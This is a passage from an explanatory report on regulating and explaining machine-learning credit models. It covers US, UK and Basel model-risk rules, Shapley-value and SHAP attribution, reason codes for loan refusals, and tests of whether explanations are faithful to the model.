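A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models. For the largest banks, the most important change for deep learning is that they may now measure how a network's inputs affect its output, or benchmark the network against other models, instead of justifying it by theory. Under the 2011 standard, a developer who could not say why a network's hidden neurons should predict default had trouble meeting the requirements. If a network and a set of boosted trees disagree about an applicant, though, benchmarking does not show which is right, and if they agree, they may share the same mistake.

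The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk poorly. A bank that never tests its credit model therefore still runs a legal risk, but an examiner can no longer object merely because the bank departed from the guidance.

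The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook had called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its purpose. American supervisors thus withdrew one of their most explicit statements about explainability.

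The change provides a test of the opacity argument. If the old guidance was a major obstacle to using neural networks, they should now spread faster in American lending than in countries whose rules stayed the same, but it is too early to tell whether they are.

SR 26-2 covers an ordinary neural network that scores applicants, but it excludes AI agents and generative AI, which it does not define. Some models are therefore hard to classify. Nubank's nuFormer, for example, estimates the risk of default, but part of its training resembles a language model's. An American bank with a similar model could argue either that it is generative AI or that it isn't, though its use in lending suggests that the guidance should apply.

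American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns banks not to treat the exclusion as relief, because examiners will still ask how they test and challenge these systems. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label. That finding was made under an Act that requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, so it did not make the guidance binding. But banks had treated the guidance as close to compulsory, and some may continue to do so. Politics could also reverse the trend. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

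### "Super intelligence" and the OCC's examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The term "super intelligence" follows a recent executive order. It is misleading because the OCC (2026) uses it for everything previously called artificial intelligence, including a modest credit model. In practice the framework is meant more for generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 covers the rest.

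The OCC's framework ranks systems by the harm they could do, how much authority the bank gives them, and how closely people supervise them. Technical sophistication and opacity matter less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among several factors a bank may consider when it rates a system's risk. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, and the law firm adds that their legal obligations stay the same, although opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach.

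*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports three main objections from Better Markets, the campaign group that wants every refusal explained. The group said the OCC's framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

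The complaint about refusals is a fair criticism of the framework, but it overstates the danger to applicants, who still have a right to reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. However, no supervisory standard sets how accurate those reasons must be when a language model makes the assessment. The wording gives Better Markets some support on the other two points. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, while Morrison Foerster's summary says boards and senior managers can set one if they choose. The two statements are compatible, but a bank could reasonably wonder whether the OCC would prefer it to set one. The framework says boards "may" assign responsibility, which is much weaker than saying they must answer for the result.

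### Britain, Europe and the BIS proposal

British supervisors cover a narrower range of banks but a wider range of models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), in force since May 2024, applies to firms that have permission to calculate their capital with internal models. It covers every model that informs those firms' business decisions, regardless of who built it or what technology it uses, so generative AI is not exempt. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it also treats a lack of explainability as adding to a model's complexity, and more complex models receive more scrutiny. A small British lender without an internal capital model is outside its scope, even if it scores every applicant with a deep network.

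Banks face the strictest requirements to understand the models they use to calculate capital. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first proposed letting banks use their own estimates of default risk, it warned in 2001 that a "black box" that a bank's own staff did not understand would inspire no confidence. Rules for these models still require "plausible and intuitive" results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite two Dutch supervisors who see this as a difficulty for machine learning, which sometimes produces estimates that are counterintuitive but more accurate. A bank would lose much of the benefit of a complex model by discarding every surprising result, but would let in some errors by accepting them all. The European Banking Authority responded in 2023 by asking banks to avoid unnecessary complexity and balance performance against explainability. Banks can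 meet the requirement, since Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that under all these regimes, an opaque model in an important use gets a high risk rating, which brings more demands for explanation even though such a model is the hardest to explain. They propose that supervisors sometimes waive part of the explainability standard if a complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones and falls only slightly short of the standard. In exchange, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, keep people in control and install circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme conditions.

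For capital, they suggest allowing complex models only for certain exposures or setting a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the current international standard, the floor is 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. If those formulas give $1 billion and the bank's models give $600 million, the bank must hold $725 million. A floor of 85 percent for opaque models would raise that to $850 million. The bank could still use the network, but it would gain less from any mistake that made its loans look safer than they are.

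Few credit models would qualify for the proposed waiver today. An AUC only 0.01 higher than that of boosted trees is hardly a significant improvement, particularly if the network also understates the default rate. Networks trained on transaction histories would be more likely to qualify.

### Can performance replace understanding?

The waiver is based on the assumption that good enough evidence of performance can make up for not knowing how a model works. Medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) provides similar evidence for an opaque model. About 106,000 Swedish women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected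 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial produced these results without anyone having to explain how the network read an X-ray. However, radiologists still made the decisions, so the results support using AI with radiologists rather than the network alone.

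The researchers could count missed cancers because a woman with a clear result could still be diagnosed later. A lender has no such follow-up for the people it refused. It could still run a trial by assigning applicants at random to the old or the new model and comparing the profits. This would show which model was more profitable, but not how many good borrowers each had turned away.

In such a trial, the generous lender described earlier would need roughly 200,000 loans under each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the better model's advantage. That model reduced defaults from 240 to 228 among 8,000 approvals, or from 3.0 to 2.85 percent. At 8,000 loans a year, making enough loans would take 50 years. The lender could shorten the trial considerably by randomising only the applicants on whom the models disagree, but it would then have to lend to some people whom one of the models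 rated as too risky. A lender with a million applications a year could make enough loans in six months and then wait for the outcomes. The largest lenders can therefore prove their models' performance most easily, and they can also best afford to study how their models work.

Even a very large trial would test the models in only one state of the economy. From four hundred thousand loans made in the same calm year, a bank could learn a lot about that year's borrowers but almost nothing about a recession. The United States had only four recessions between 1990 and 2020, and each hit different people. The 2011 guidance warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, and that bankers may believe a model is safe only because the results have favoured them.

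A stress test only partly shows how a model will behave in conditions outside its training data. A bank can run any model with unemployment set to 12 percent, but if the rate never passed 6 percent in that data, the prediction depends on the type of model. Boosted trees give the same prediction at 12 percent as at 6, because they have no splits above the highest value in the training data. A neural network extrapolates from its fitted curve in a way that no developer chose. Logistic regression extends a straight line in log odds, which may also be wrong, but an analyst can read the slope and decide whether it is plausible.

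Understanding a model can also expose a fault that every available test would miss. Suppose a lender trains a model on loans from 2020 and 2021, when government support helped many people who lost their jobs to keep paying. The model learns that job loss hardly matters, and it passes tests on other loans from those years. If the model were a scorecard, a validator would see a weight near zero for job loss and ask why. If it were a neural network that inferred job loss from a gap in salary payments, the validator would have no job-loss input to examine, and the lender might discover the problem only after the support ended.

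Even when a model is easy to read, people may not ask the right questions about it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together. The Gaussian copula, a formula widely used to value bundles of mortgages, often reduced that risk to a single correlation figure, which many people could read but too few challenged.

Evidence that a model performs well comes closest to replacing an understanding of how it works in card fraud detection, where feedback is quick. Such evidence may also be enough for small, short loans if the lender is large, limits how much it lends through the new model, and keeps a scorecard ready to replace it. The evidence is the weakest substitute for understanding in 30-year mortgages and bank capital. By the time the bank has it, the loans are already on its books, and switching models will not remove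 them.

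## Dividing a score among its inputs

A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network needs an attribution, a calculation that divides an applicant's score among the inputs, before it can list its reasons for a refusal. The usual methods build on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint venture among its members. In lending, the formula is used to divide the gap between the refused applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among the inputs.

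### The Shapley value

The invented lender from earlier uses the formula

log odds of default = −4 + 1.0U + 1.2M + 0.6Y + 0.8UM

where U is high card use, M a missed payment and Y a short credit history. The refused applicant has all three marks against her and scores −0.4. A reference applicant with none of them scores −4, so the gap is 3.6.

Dividing the score starts with the reference applicant's record, whose inputs are changed one at a time to the refused applicant's values. The short history adds 0.6 regardless of the order. High card use adds 1.0 if it is added to the record before the missed payment and 1.8 if it is added afterwards, because having both adds a further 0.8. For the same reason, the missed payment adds 1.2 before high card use and 2.0 after it.

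The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over every possible order of the inputs. Card use comes before the missed payment in three of the six orders here, so its value is halfway between 1.0 and 1.8, or 1.4. The missed payment gets 1.6 and the short history 0.6, and the three values add up to the whole gap.

For input i among n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

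The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The second bracket is therefore what input i adds after those in S, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before it. For card use, the terms are:

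| Inputs already switched | Share of orders | Effect of adding high card use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1.0 |
| Missed payment | 1/6 | 1.8 |
| Short history | 1/6 | 1.0 |
| Missed payment and short history | 1/3 | 1.8 |

Shapley proved that only this formula has all of the following properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the gap.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get the same value.
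- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, each input's value is the sum of its values in those two.

The example shows why no other division satisfies all four properties. The lender's formula adds four pieces to the starting value: 1.0 for card use, 1.2 for a missed payment, 0.6 for a short history, and 0.8 for card use and a missed payment together. Linearity lets us divide each piece separately. The dummy property gives an input nothing from a piece that doesn't involve it. Symmetry and efficiency then require card use and the missed payment to get 0.4 each from the piece they share. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the same argument applies to any model, because its scores can always be split into pieces like these.

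Splitting the shared piece equally is a convention, though many people seem to find it natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small decision tree in which having both a cough and a fever raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80. When they asked how much of the 60-point rise each symptom should account for, the most common answer was half. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four properties are often too restrictive and proposes a variant that uses knowledge of cause and effect. For example, if losing a job led someone to miss a payment, the job loss might reasonably be given more than half of the two events' joint effect.

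The result also depends on whether the lender divides log odds or probabilities. In probabilities, the gap between the two applicants is 38 percentage points, of which the missed payment accounts for 17, card use for 15 and the short history for 6. The ranking is the same as in log odds, but the effect of the short history, which is constant in log odds, now depends on when it enters the calculation. It adds 1.4 points if it enters first and 13 points if it enters last.

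### Changing the reference applicant

The lender could instead compare the refused applicant with someone it approved despite a mark or two. The table shows how the division changes.

| Marks against the reference applicant | Reference score | Gap | Card use | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Missed payment | −2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
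| Card use, short history | −2.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Missed payment, short history | −2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

An input can explain the difference between two applicants' scores only if the applicants differ on that input, so the reasons for a refusal depend on who the refused applicant is compared with. When a refused applicant with a missed payment is compared with someone who has a clean credit record, the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal. If the comparison is instead with someone who passed despite a missed payment, card use becomes the main reason and the missed payment is no longer listed, even though the model and the refused applicant are the same.

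Averaging over several reference applicants does not remove the problem. The last two rows show the applicants who came closest to refusal but still passed. Averaging their results gives 1.0 to the missed payment and 0.9 to card use, which looks like two reasons of nearly equal weight, although each comparison produced only one reason.

### What to put in place of an absent input

The calculation requires scores for records missing some of the refused applicant's inputs, but most models can't score an incomplete record. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways to fill the gaps. Baseline Shapley, the version used so far, takes the missing values from one reference applicant. Another version averages the results over many reference applicants. A third, the conditional version, averages the scores of past applicants who share the values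 still present.

The conditional version can give credit to an input the model never uses. Suppose a model scores only missed payments, but in the lender's records the people who missed payments are exactly those with high card use. Knowing an applicant's card use then reveals whether she missed a payment, so the conditional version gives card use half the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicted the progress of diabetes from three of ten available inputs. The conditional version gave credit to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley correctly gave them none.

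This is a serious drawback for an American lender, which may give only reasons that relate to factors it actually scored, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes. *Explaining Risks* (2025), which covers financial models, also prefers Baseline Shapley because it preserves more of the desirable properties.

Baseline Shapley can create impossible applicants. If it combines the reference applicant's zero card balance with the refused applicant's 90 percent card use, the model scores a record that could not exist. That score may be meaningless, because the training data contained nothing similar. The conditional version avoids such records, but it has too little data when inputs take many values. If no past applicant shares any of the refused applicant's exact values, such as her income or balance, it gives every input an equal share, regardless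 of how much each affects the model's score.

### Methods for large models

Three inputs produce only eight records to score, but 20 produce about a million and 100 produce more than 10³⁰. Lenders therefore use methods that approximate the Shapley values or exploit the model's structure. Several of these methods belong to a family called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

| Method | Models it works on | What replaces an absent input |
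|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Values from a sample of applicants, as if inputs were unrelated |
| TreeSHAP, original version | Trees | An average of both branches, weighted by past applicants |
| TreeSHAP, interventional version | Trees | Values from chosen reference applicants |
| Integrated gradients | Smooth models, such as neural networks | The reference value, reached gradually |
| LIME | Any | Typically an average value |

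*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which treats each input as a switch that is on for the refused applicant's value and off for a replacement. The method scores a sample of records with different switches on, then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from the switches. If the regression used every possible record and the right weights, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. These weights are largest for records with nearly all switches on or nearly all off. With ten inputs, a record with one switch on has 70 times the weight of a record with five. In practice the method uses only a small fraction of the possible records, so its results contain some sampling error.

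TreeSHAP calculates exact values for boosted trees. Because of linearity, it can divide each tree's output separately and add the results. Within a tree, it tracks the share of all possible sets of inputs that would lead to each end point, so it never has to list the sets. If an input is absent when the tree splits on it, the original version follows both branches and weights them. For example, if 30 percent of past applicants at that split had high card use, the high branch gets a weight of 0.3 and the low branch 0.7. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

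According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), lenders often use the slower interventional version for boosted trees because research suggests it is more accurate. This version also lets them choose the reference applicants.

For neural networks, they tend to use integrated gradients. Instead of switching inputs one at a time, this method moves all of them together in a straight line from the reference values x′ to the refused applicant's values x. It measures how steeply the score f rises with each input along the way:

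IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference applicant to 1 at the refused one. In the example, the slope for card use is 1.0 + 0.8α, which averages 1.4 along the line, the same as the Shapley value. A computer estimates the average from a limited number of points, so it doesn't need to score every combination of inputs. The method does not work on trees, because their scores change in jumps and have no useful slope.

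The two methods can give different results. Suppose the lender's model contained 0.8UM² instead of 0.8UM. Since M is always 0 or 1, every applicant's score and Shapley values would stay the same. But integrated gradients would give card use 1.27 instead of 1.4, and the missed payment 1.73 instead of 1.6. This is because integrated gradients follows a line between the two applicants that passes through records with half a missed payment. The formulas differ there, although no such applicant exists. This matters less for inputs such as income, which can take intermediate values.

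LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", scores records similar to the refused applicant's and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to closer records. Suppose it used her record and three others, each with a different one of her marks removed. The linear model would give card use 1.8, the missed payment 2.0 and the short history 0.6. These add up to 4.4, which is more than the gap of 3.6. LIME counts the joint effect of card use and the missed payment twice, because removing either one also removes that effect.

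Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights, which its developers chose by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values. LIME is also poorly suited to explaining refusals because the reference applicant may be far from the refused one, and a linear model that is accurate near one may be wrong near the other. Some lenders once approximated their entire model with a single linear model and explained that instead. FinRegLab says lenders should not use such approximations for adverse action notices because the results are too inaccurate.

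### A bank's procedure

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure developed at the American bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a reference point among the applicants it would approve, calculates the gap in log odds between that point and the declined applicant, and uses Baseline Shapley to divide the gap among the inputs. The procedure treats closely related inputs as one.

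They tested the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Their model was a neural network with three hidden layers and ten inputs, constrained so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the estimated risk. They argue that any credit model should meet such constraints, since otherwise the reasons given for its decisions may make no sense to an applicant. The constraints did not reduce accuracy in this test. The AUC on new data was 0.797, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network.

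The lender in the test refused anyone with more than a 25 percent chance of default. The reference point had a 1.6 percent chance. One refused applicant had a 29 percent chance, and the length of her credit history accounted for 59 percent of the gap in log odds between her and the reference point. Two counts of recent credit inquiries together accounted for another 36 percent. Like the reference point, she had no overdue accounts, so that input contributed nothing.

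A second applicant had an 86 percent chance of default. The table compares two ways of dividing his gap of 5.91. In the middle column, each input gets its own value, and the values of related inputs are then added. In the last column, related inputs enter the calculation as a single group.

| Reason | Values added afterwards | Inputs grouped beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue accounts (three inputs) | 4.55 | 4.48 |
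| Length of credit history | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Balances (two inputs) | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Card and credit use (two inputs) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Credit inquiries (two inputs) | 0 | 0 |

Without grouping, two of the three largest values were for the number of accounts at least 30 days late in the past year and the total amount overdue, which are versions of the same problem. Grouping them makes room on the notice for other reasons.

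Nair and colleagues also object to explaining decisions made by trees. A tree that splits at 50 percent card use gives different scores to people at 49 and 51 percent, and the difference would be the same at 49.9 and 50.1 percent. The objection also applies to scorecards that sort card use into bands. A smooth neural network is easier to explain in this respect than a tree or a scorecard, though combining many trees makes the jumps smaller.

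### From attribution to reason code

Lenders follow much the same steps in practice, but they use different references. FinRegLab reports that many SHAP tools use a random sample of past applicants unless the lender specifies another group. Many lenders choose approved applicants instead, because the notice has to explain a refusal. Others use everyone who applied, or compare the applicant with the best score anyone could achieve. The last option has the advantage that the reasons don't change when the lender moves its cutoff, but they can include falling short of a standard that most approved borrowers don't meet.

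The next step is to group the inputs, most commonly by calculating a value for each one and adding up the values that belong to the same reason. FinRegLab considers this valid for Shapley values because they are designed to be added. Upstart, an early adopter of complex lending models, describes doing the same in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*.

Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum of the values given to a group's inputs generally differs from the value the group would get as a single input. Suppose a model adds 0.9 to the log odds only for people with a high card balance, a low credit limit and a missed payment. If the three inputs are valued separately, each gets 0.3, so card debt (balance and limit together) gets 0.6 and the missed payment gets 0.3. If balance and limit are treated as one input, card debt and the missed payment get 0.45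 each.

Both divisions account for the whole gap. But with separate values, card debt gets twice as much as the missed payment only because the developer recorded the debt in two columns. Grouping beforehand avoids this. It also keeps balance, limit and card use consistent, since card use is the balance divided by the limit. The lender cannot get the group values by adding up ordinary TreeSHAP output, so it needs a different calculation. With six groups, that takes only 64 scores for each reference applicant.

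After grouping the inputs, the lender still has to choose the wording, because a large value for card debt does not show whether to write "high balance", "low limit" or "high card use". FinRegLab advises assigning almost every input to only one reason, and not combining two inputs just because they are correlated. The lender then ranks the reasons by how much they raised the applicant's risk and puts the top few on the notice, using the standard phrase, or reason code, for each.

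A reason given to an applicant can name the right input but get the direction of its effect wrong. Many models rate people who hardly use their credit as riskier than those who use a moderate amount, so "credit use too high" would be false for some applicants even if credit use was correctly the top reason. Some lenders force the model to treat the effect as running in one direction, which can reduce accuracy. Upstart instead works out the direction for each applicant and adds it to the reason.

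### How often the comparison group matters

Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much the choice of reference applicants affects the leading reason. They simulated credit records, trained boosted trees on them, and refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. In each of five runs, they compared 400 refused applicants with people who had only just passed. One set of comparisons used 50 of these people, chosen at random. The other used the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, meaning those the trees most often sent to the same end points.

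Changing the reference applicants changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. Keeping the reference applicants fixed and replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for 7 percent. The lender's choice of reference applicants therefore affected the reasons much more than errors in the model did.

The table shows the simulated applicant with the largest change. She had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53 percent of her credit limit of about $31,000.

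| | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Average card use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card debt | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other contributions | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of their credit as she did but had better payment records, so late payments explain more than the whole gap. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so card debt is the main difference. Card debt counted slightly in her favour against the random group, so the lender would leave it off the notice based on that comparison rather than just list it lower.

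The first comparison would also list the length of her credit history as a reason, even though her oldest account was more than 24 years old. That reason is accurate, because the simulation is designed to make a long history riskier for people with high card use, but it would baffle any applicant.

There is no mathematical reason to prefer one group over the other. The random group is closer to one of the comparisons in the official commentary on Regulation B. An applicant might ask why people like her got the loan when she didn't, and comparing her with the similar group better answers that question. A lender could defend either choice, but it should choose one group in advance and use it for everyone, because choosing case by case would let it pick whichever reason was most convenient.

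### What moved the score and what reveals default

An attribution shows which inputs moved the score, but those inputs may add little information about whether the applicant will default. Suppose a lender records the same missed payment in two columns. A model might use both, and an attribution would then split the missed payment's effect on the score between them. But someone who knew one column would learn nothing from the other.

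Sudjianto and Burakov measure this separately with what they call conditional weight of evidence. It is the change in the log odds of default from learning one characteristic when the rest of the record is already known:

W = log odds of default given the full record − log odds of default given everything except that characteristic

In the example with two identical columns, W is zero for each column. W is 0.81 in the earlier case where one more fact raised an applicant's risk from 10 to 20 percent.

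In the simulation, card debt contributed 0.42 on average to the score gap between refused applicants and the random near-passers. But it added only 0.19 to the log odds of default once the rest of the record was known. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different comparisons, but much of the information card debt gave about financial stress was also available from late payments and credit inquiries.

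The two measures can also differ in the other direction. For the applicant in the table, card debt contributed −0.07 to the score gap with the random group, yet it had a W of 1.05. Her card debt matched that group's average, but it was a bad sign given the rest of her record.

The reasons in an adverse action notice must explain the score, so only the attribution can supply them. Conditional evidence is more useful to a credit analyst who wants to know whether an input gives the bank new information. It is also harder to estimate, because a lender normally sees outcomes only for the people it approved. When Sudjianto and Burakov calculated W for the simulation's approved borrowers alone, the figure for refused applicants' card debt differed by an average of 0.54 from the figure for everyone who applied, which is more than card debt's average contribution to the score gap.

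## Whether an explanation is true to the model

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model treated a particular applicant. The reasons a lender draws from Shapley values may not be faithful, even though the values always add up to the gap between two applicants' scores. American law similarly requires the reasons in an adverse action notice to accurately describe the factors the lender scored.

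An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, stable and useful. Suppose the invented lender told its refused applicant that her income was too low. The reason is plausible, since people with low incomes find loans harder to repay. It is stable if she gets the same answer every time she applies, and useful if it leads her to ask for a smaller loan. But it is false, because the lender's model uses only card use, missed payments and length of credit history. A faithful reason can also be implausible, like the 24-year credit history that counted against one of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants.

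### Measuring faithfulness

Because nobody has a complete account of how a large network reaches its scores, researchers test an explanation indirectly. They change the applicant's record, score it again and check whether the new score fits the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, examines eight measures that work this way. Three of them show how much the choice of measure matters. In the formulas below, s(x) is the score of record x, and a higher score means more risk.

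Infidelity tests the values in an attribution. The tester changes the record by some amount I, for example by removing the mark for high card use, and compares the actual fall in the score with the fall that the values φ predict:

infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

For yes-or-no inputs, φ·I is just the sum of the values of the inputs the tester removed. A lower infidelity is better.

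Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a list of reasons, regardless of the size of each:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the listed factors)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the listed factors)

Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the listed factors produce nearly the whole score by themselves. High comprehensiveness is also good, because it means the score falls a lot without them.

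Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can contradict one another. In their example, a model has four yes-or-no inputs, A to D, and gives a score of 20 to a record with all four. Removing A alone lowers the score to 8, while removing B, C or D alone lowers it only to 17, 18 or 19, respectively. The table compares three explanations of the score of 20. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation lists the two inputs it gives the largest values.

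| Values for A, B, C, D | Inputs listed | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Each of the three explanations is the best on one measure. A lender that chose by infidelity would pick the one that lists A and B, which is the worst on both other measures.

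Even a single measure can rank explanations differently, depending on which changes the tester makes. For the invented lender's applicant, the Shapley values are 1.4 for card use, 1.6 for the missed payment and 0.6 for the short history, while LIME gives 1.8, 2.0 and 0.6. If the tester removes one mark at a time, LIME has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values 0.11. Removing high card use alone, for example, lowers her log odds by 1.8, which matches LIME's value. If the tester removes all three marks at once, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and LIME 0.64, because her log odds fall by 3.6 and LIME's values predict 4.4.

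Shanklin and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether an explanation is accurate before settling what claim it is meant to express, and they do not conclude that one measure is right and the others wrong. A lender that lists card use as a reason for refusal could mean that the refusal depended on it, which is what comprehensiveness measures, or that card use was enough for a refusal, which is what sufficiency measures. The lender could also mean that card use accounted for a certain share of the score, which is closer to what infidelity measures.

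### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues studied the procedure from Wells Fargo, which lists the factors with the largest Shapley values as the reasons for a refusal. They examined whether the law and the purposes of a notice can justify each choice in the procedure.

A notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, and it should help her see where she fell short. For that purpose, a reference applicant close to the cutoff is fairly clearly better than the favourable profile the bank's researchers used to illustrate their procedure, which was at the 75th percentile on every input. The procedure allows either choice.

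The purpose does not clearly determine how an explanation should treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high card use add 4 to her log odds when both are present but nothing when only one is. Her late payments add 3 and her credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the high card use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting her card use alone would lower her log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had misreported her card use, nothing in the notice would lead her to check it.

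Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this case but fail in others. Suppose a model applies the same single penalty whether an applicant has one of two marks or both. Removing one mark from an applicant with both would leave the penalty in place, so neither mark would seem to matter. Regulation B does not say how to treat joint effects. A lender can therefore calculate its Shapley values correctly and still face a fair complaint that it left out the most important reason.

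### Tests on underwriting models

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report the best evidence on how explanation tools perform with real credit data. Working with FinRegLab, they trained models on American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, including a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose chance of default was above 10 percent according to the boosted trees, and treated them as refused. Five companies and the research team used their tools to name four inputs behind each refusal.

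The researchers did not know the true reasons, so they judged the answers indirectly. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. In the perturbation test, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far her predicted risk fell. The neighbour test resembles sufficiency, and the perturbation test resembles comprehensiveness.

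The table shows average results. "SHAP" covers the four tools that listed the inputs with the largest positive Shapley values, and "random" means four inputs chosen at random.

| Model | Tool | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models | LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
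| Complex models | Random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

SHAP clearly did better on the complex models. LIME was only slightly better than random choice in the neighbour test, and changing the inputs it named raised the predicted risk a little on average. Part of the gap may come from how people used LIME. Two of the three LIME results ranked inputs by the absolute size of their effect. This ranking could list a factor that counted strongly in an applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. SHAP also did worse with this ranking.

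The two tests favoured different tools on the logistic regression. SHAP better identified inputs that refused applicants had in common, but changing the inputs LIME identified lowered the predicted risk more. The averages cover only a few tools, whose results varied widely. Still, they suggest that measures of faithfulness can conflict on real credit data as well as in a constructed example.

Even with the best tool, changing the four inputs it identified led a complex model to approve only 15 percent of refused applicants. The tool's reasons may still be true, because a complex model has many closely related inputs. A person who paid off a debt would usually improve several of them together, whereas the test changed only four.

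Because the credit bureau hid the descriptions of some inputs, the researchers could not turn those inputs into reason codes or assess complete notices. Without the true reasons, they also could not measure how often a tool was right, so they could only compare it with other tools and with simple benchmarks.

### Disagreement and instability

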